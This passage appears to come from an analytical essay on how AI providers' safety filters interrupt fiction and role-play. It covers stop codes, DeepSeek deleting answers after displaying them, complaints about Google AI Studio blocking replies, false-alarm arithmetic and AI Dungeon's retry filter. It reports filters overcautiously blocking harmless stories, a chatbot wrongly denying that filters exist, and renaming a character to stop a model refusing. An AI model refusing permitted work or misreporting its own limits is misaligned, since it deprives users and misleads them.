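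Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a filter for sexual content, defined as references to sexual acts or other lewd content, which would include a good deal of ordinary fiction. This filter has been off by default since Gemini 2.5, so it can interrupt a love scene only if a developer has turned it on. Other Google filters are always on, including one for child sexual abuse material.

### What the codes reveal

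The companies use different codes for the same events. The table combines Anthropic's list with the lists in Google's cloud documentation and OpenAI's *Chat*, a reference page for developers.

| Why the reply ended | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural end | end_turn | stop | STOP |
| Stop signal chosen by the developer | stop_sequence | stop | STOP |
| Length limit for the reply | max_tokens | length | MAX_TOKENS |
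| Full context window | model_context_window_exceeded | none listed | none listed |
| Safety filter | refusal | content_filter | SAFETY, PROHIBITED_CONTENT or SPII (sensitive personal information) |
| Possible copied text | none listed | none listed | RECITATION |

OpenAI and Google use the same code for a natural end and a developer's stop signal, which can hide the cause of a broken scene. Suppose a role-play app uses "Mara:" as a stop signal so that the model doesn't write the user's lines. If another character reads aloud a letter that begins "Mara: forgive me", the reply ends just before the name. Anthropic would return "stop_sequence", but OpenAI and Google would return the same code as for a finished story.

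Google's RECITATION code means that the text may repeat an existing source. A request for a ballad in a traditional style might conceivably trigger it if the model starts to reproduce a real one. OpenAI's "content_filter" means that a filter omitted some content, but the code's entry doesn't specify what kind.

### Finished replies that disappear

A filter that checks the finished reply can consider the whole text, which helps if an early passage becomes objectionable only in light of a later one. But if the app has been streaming the reply and it fails the check, the app has to remove text the reader has already seen.

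In January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot removed some answers after displaying them. Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, tested it in Chinese and English for the German broadcaster DW. Asked in English whether Taiwan is a sovereign state, the chatbot wrote a 662-word analysis of Taiwan's government and legal status. Seconds later, "Let's talk about something else" replaced the analysis. The same thing happened to English answers about Taiwan's political parties, Tibet and the detention camps in Xinjiang, generally within two seconds, but a 740-word guide to Taiwanese food stayed on the screen.

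The deletions probably came from a filter outside the model, because DeepSeek kept returning the same stock sentence. A model that backtracks can also remove text that a reader has seen, but it then writes a new answer. The difference between languages also suggests a filter. In English, the chatbot wrote answers that the filter then removed. In Chinese, it mostly gave the government's position or avoided the question, so the model's own training may have been enough to keep those answers acceptable. Li's questions weren't creative prompts, and the test can't show how DeepSeek behaves now.

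Google AI Studio is a site where developers can try out Google's models, but many people have used it to write fiction and role-play. In 2026, some of them complained that whole replies were disappearing. According to the first message in *Content blocked bug*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users could previously keep what the model had written before a filter stopped it, but now the words "Content blocked" replaced the entire reply.

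A user in *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?* said the filtering changed around 11 March. Others gave examples of what was blocked, including a scene of a baby eating ice cream and a text that one user had tried five times to generate. Several complained that blocked replies still counted towards their usage limits. These users were annoyed and picked their own examples, so their reports can't show how often the filter was wrong.

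Google's answers were brief and not entirely consistent. In *Content blocked bug*, a poster whom other users addressed as a Google representative called the change a safety update. In *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, another apparent representative had not seen the change but said the system "seems to be working as intended". This person asked for a recording and added that AI Studio "is not a creative writing platform". Users posted screenshots, then complained that they had heard nothing more.

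Google's *Safety settings* documentation supports the main complaint about blocking, confirming that when a filter blocks a reply, Google's interface returns an error and none of the blocked text. The documentation may also explain why some users found that switching the filters off made no difference, since built-in child-safety protections stay on whatever the settings. One of these protections might have wrongly flagged the baby with the ice cream, though nobody outside Google could see which filter had acted.

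One user asked the chatbot what had happened, and its answer firmly denied that there were any blocks or filters on its end. This denial is very weak evidence, because Google's filters give the model no feedback when they block a reply.

### How false alarms add up

A filter's false alarms add up over a long story, just as rare bad tokens do. If it wrongly flags harmless text with probability $a$ at each of $n$ independent checks, the chance that it stops a harmless reply is

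$$1 - (1-a)^n$$

If each filter check had a 0.1% chance of wrongly stopping the model, a short answer checked once would carry only that risk. A 4,000-token story checked every 100 tokens, or 40 times, would have about a 3.9% chance of a wrongful stop. A role-play of 20 short replies, each checked twice, would have the same total risk, spread over the conversation.

Real checks aren't independent, because they all run on the same story. If the filter passes the first page of a murder mystery, it will probably pass the similar second page. The total risk is then below 3.9%, and it would be only 0.1% if all 40 checks always gave the same result. But stories contain more violence and sex than most replies do, so the rate for each check may well be higher.

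Even a fairly accurate filter can be wrong about most of the stories it stops. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 long stories break the rules and the filter catches 95 of them. If it also stops 3.9% of the harmless ones, or about 3,900 stories, then roughly 98% of all the interruptions are mistakes. The proportion is so high because nearly all the stories are harmless.

None of the companies' pages gives a measured false-positive rate for creative writing. Anthropic acknowledges in a help article that its classifiers are intentionally broad and produce false positives. It charges for a refusal that arrives before any output only in categories where, as of September 2026, it had measured few false positives. It doesn't charge for these refusals in "general_harms", the category most likely to cover a love scene, so false positives are presumably more common there.

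Google's adjustable filters have another weakness when applied to fiction. In the Gemini interface, they block text according to how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe it is. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although most readers would find the slashing worse. Google's cloud service can also take severity into account.

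Retrying a blocked request doesn't show whether the block was a false alarm, because the model writes a new text each time and the first may have contained something that the second didn't. One person on Google's forum nevertheless counted a block as false if the same request went through on the second attempt. A fair test would send the identical text through the filter repeatedly and have people judge whether it breaks the rules.

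A provider could test its filter without the language model by running it on stories that human readers had found acceptable under its policy, at the same intervals as in a live chat. As in a test for unprompted flirtation, it would need about 3,000 stories without an alarm to rule out a false-alarm rate above one in a thousand. The provider should report results separately for romance, crime and horror, because the average could be low even if the rate in one genre were high. The choice of filter would also matter a lot, judging by how widely the results of the two detectors in the FlowGPT study differed on the same output.

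### What filters are good for

The best argument for an outside filter is that it doesn't depend on the model staying in its proper role. Changing a character's name was enough to stop Muse from refusing, but a filter for explicit text would have received much the same text under either name. A provider can also change a filter's settings without retraining the model, or set them differently for a children's app and a service for adults.

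A filter makes more sense for weapon instructions than for love scenes. Half of the instructions for a weapon is much less dangerous than all of them, so stopping partway does some good even if the classifier reacts late, whereas cutting off a love scene mostly just annoys the reader. Filters for explicit content would also miss most unprompted flirtation, because a line like "Come a little closer" contains nothing explicit. They would probably have passed Sydney's declaration of love as well.

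AI Dungeon's current filter seldom interrupts the story. After the 2021 dispute over filters, the developer, Latitude, stopped penalising players for private stories. Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* explains that the game generates several possible responses to each move. The filter checks specifically for content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. If one response fails, the player receives another. If none passes, the player sees a message explaining what happened and suggesting ways to continue.

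This greatly reduces the effect of false alarms. If the filter wrongly rejects 1% of harmless responses and its mistakes are independent, it will reject all three candidates only once in a million turns. But the candidates all continue the same scene, so whatever triggers a false alarm on one may also trigger it on the others.

The extra candidates take computing time, and the player has to wait until one passes the check. Both delays are small in a game with short turns. With a 4,000-token story, the reader would have to wait for the whole text, or the software would have to generate and check it one passage at a time.

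Extra candidates also give the filter more chances to miss something. Suppose 90% of the possible responses in a scene break the rules, and the filter misses one in ten of those. With a single response, the player would see forbidden text 9% of the time and an error message 81% of the time. With three candidates, error messages fall to 53%, but forbidden text rises to 22%. In a scene where only 1% of responses break the rules, the player would see forbidden text about 0.1% of the time with either method. Showing another candidate therefore works well for ordinary adventures, but an error message is safer when a scene produces mostly forbidden responses.
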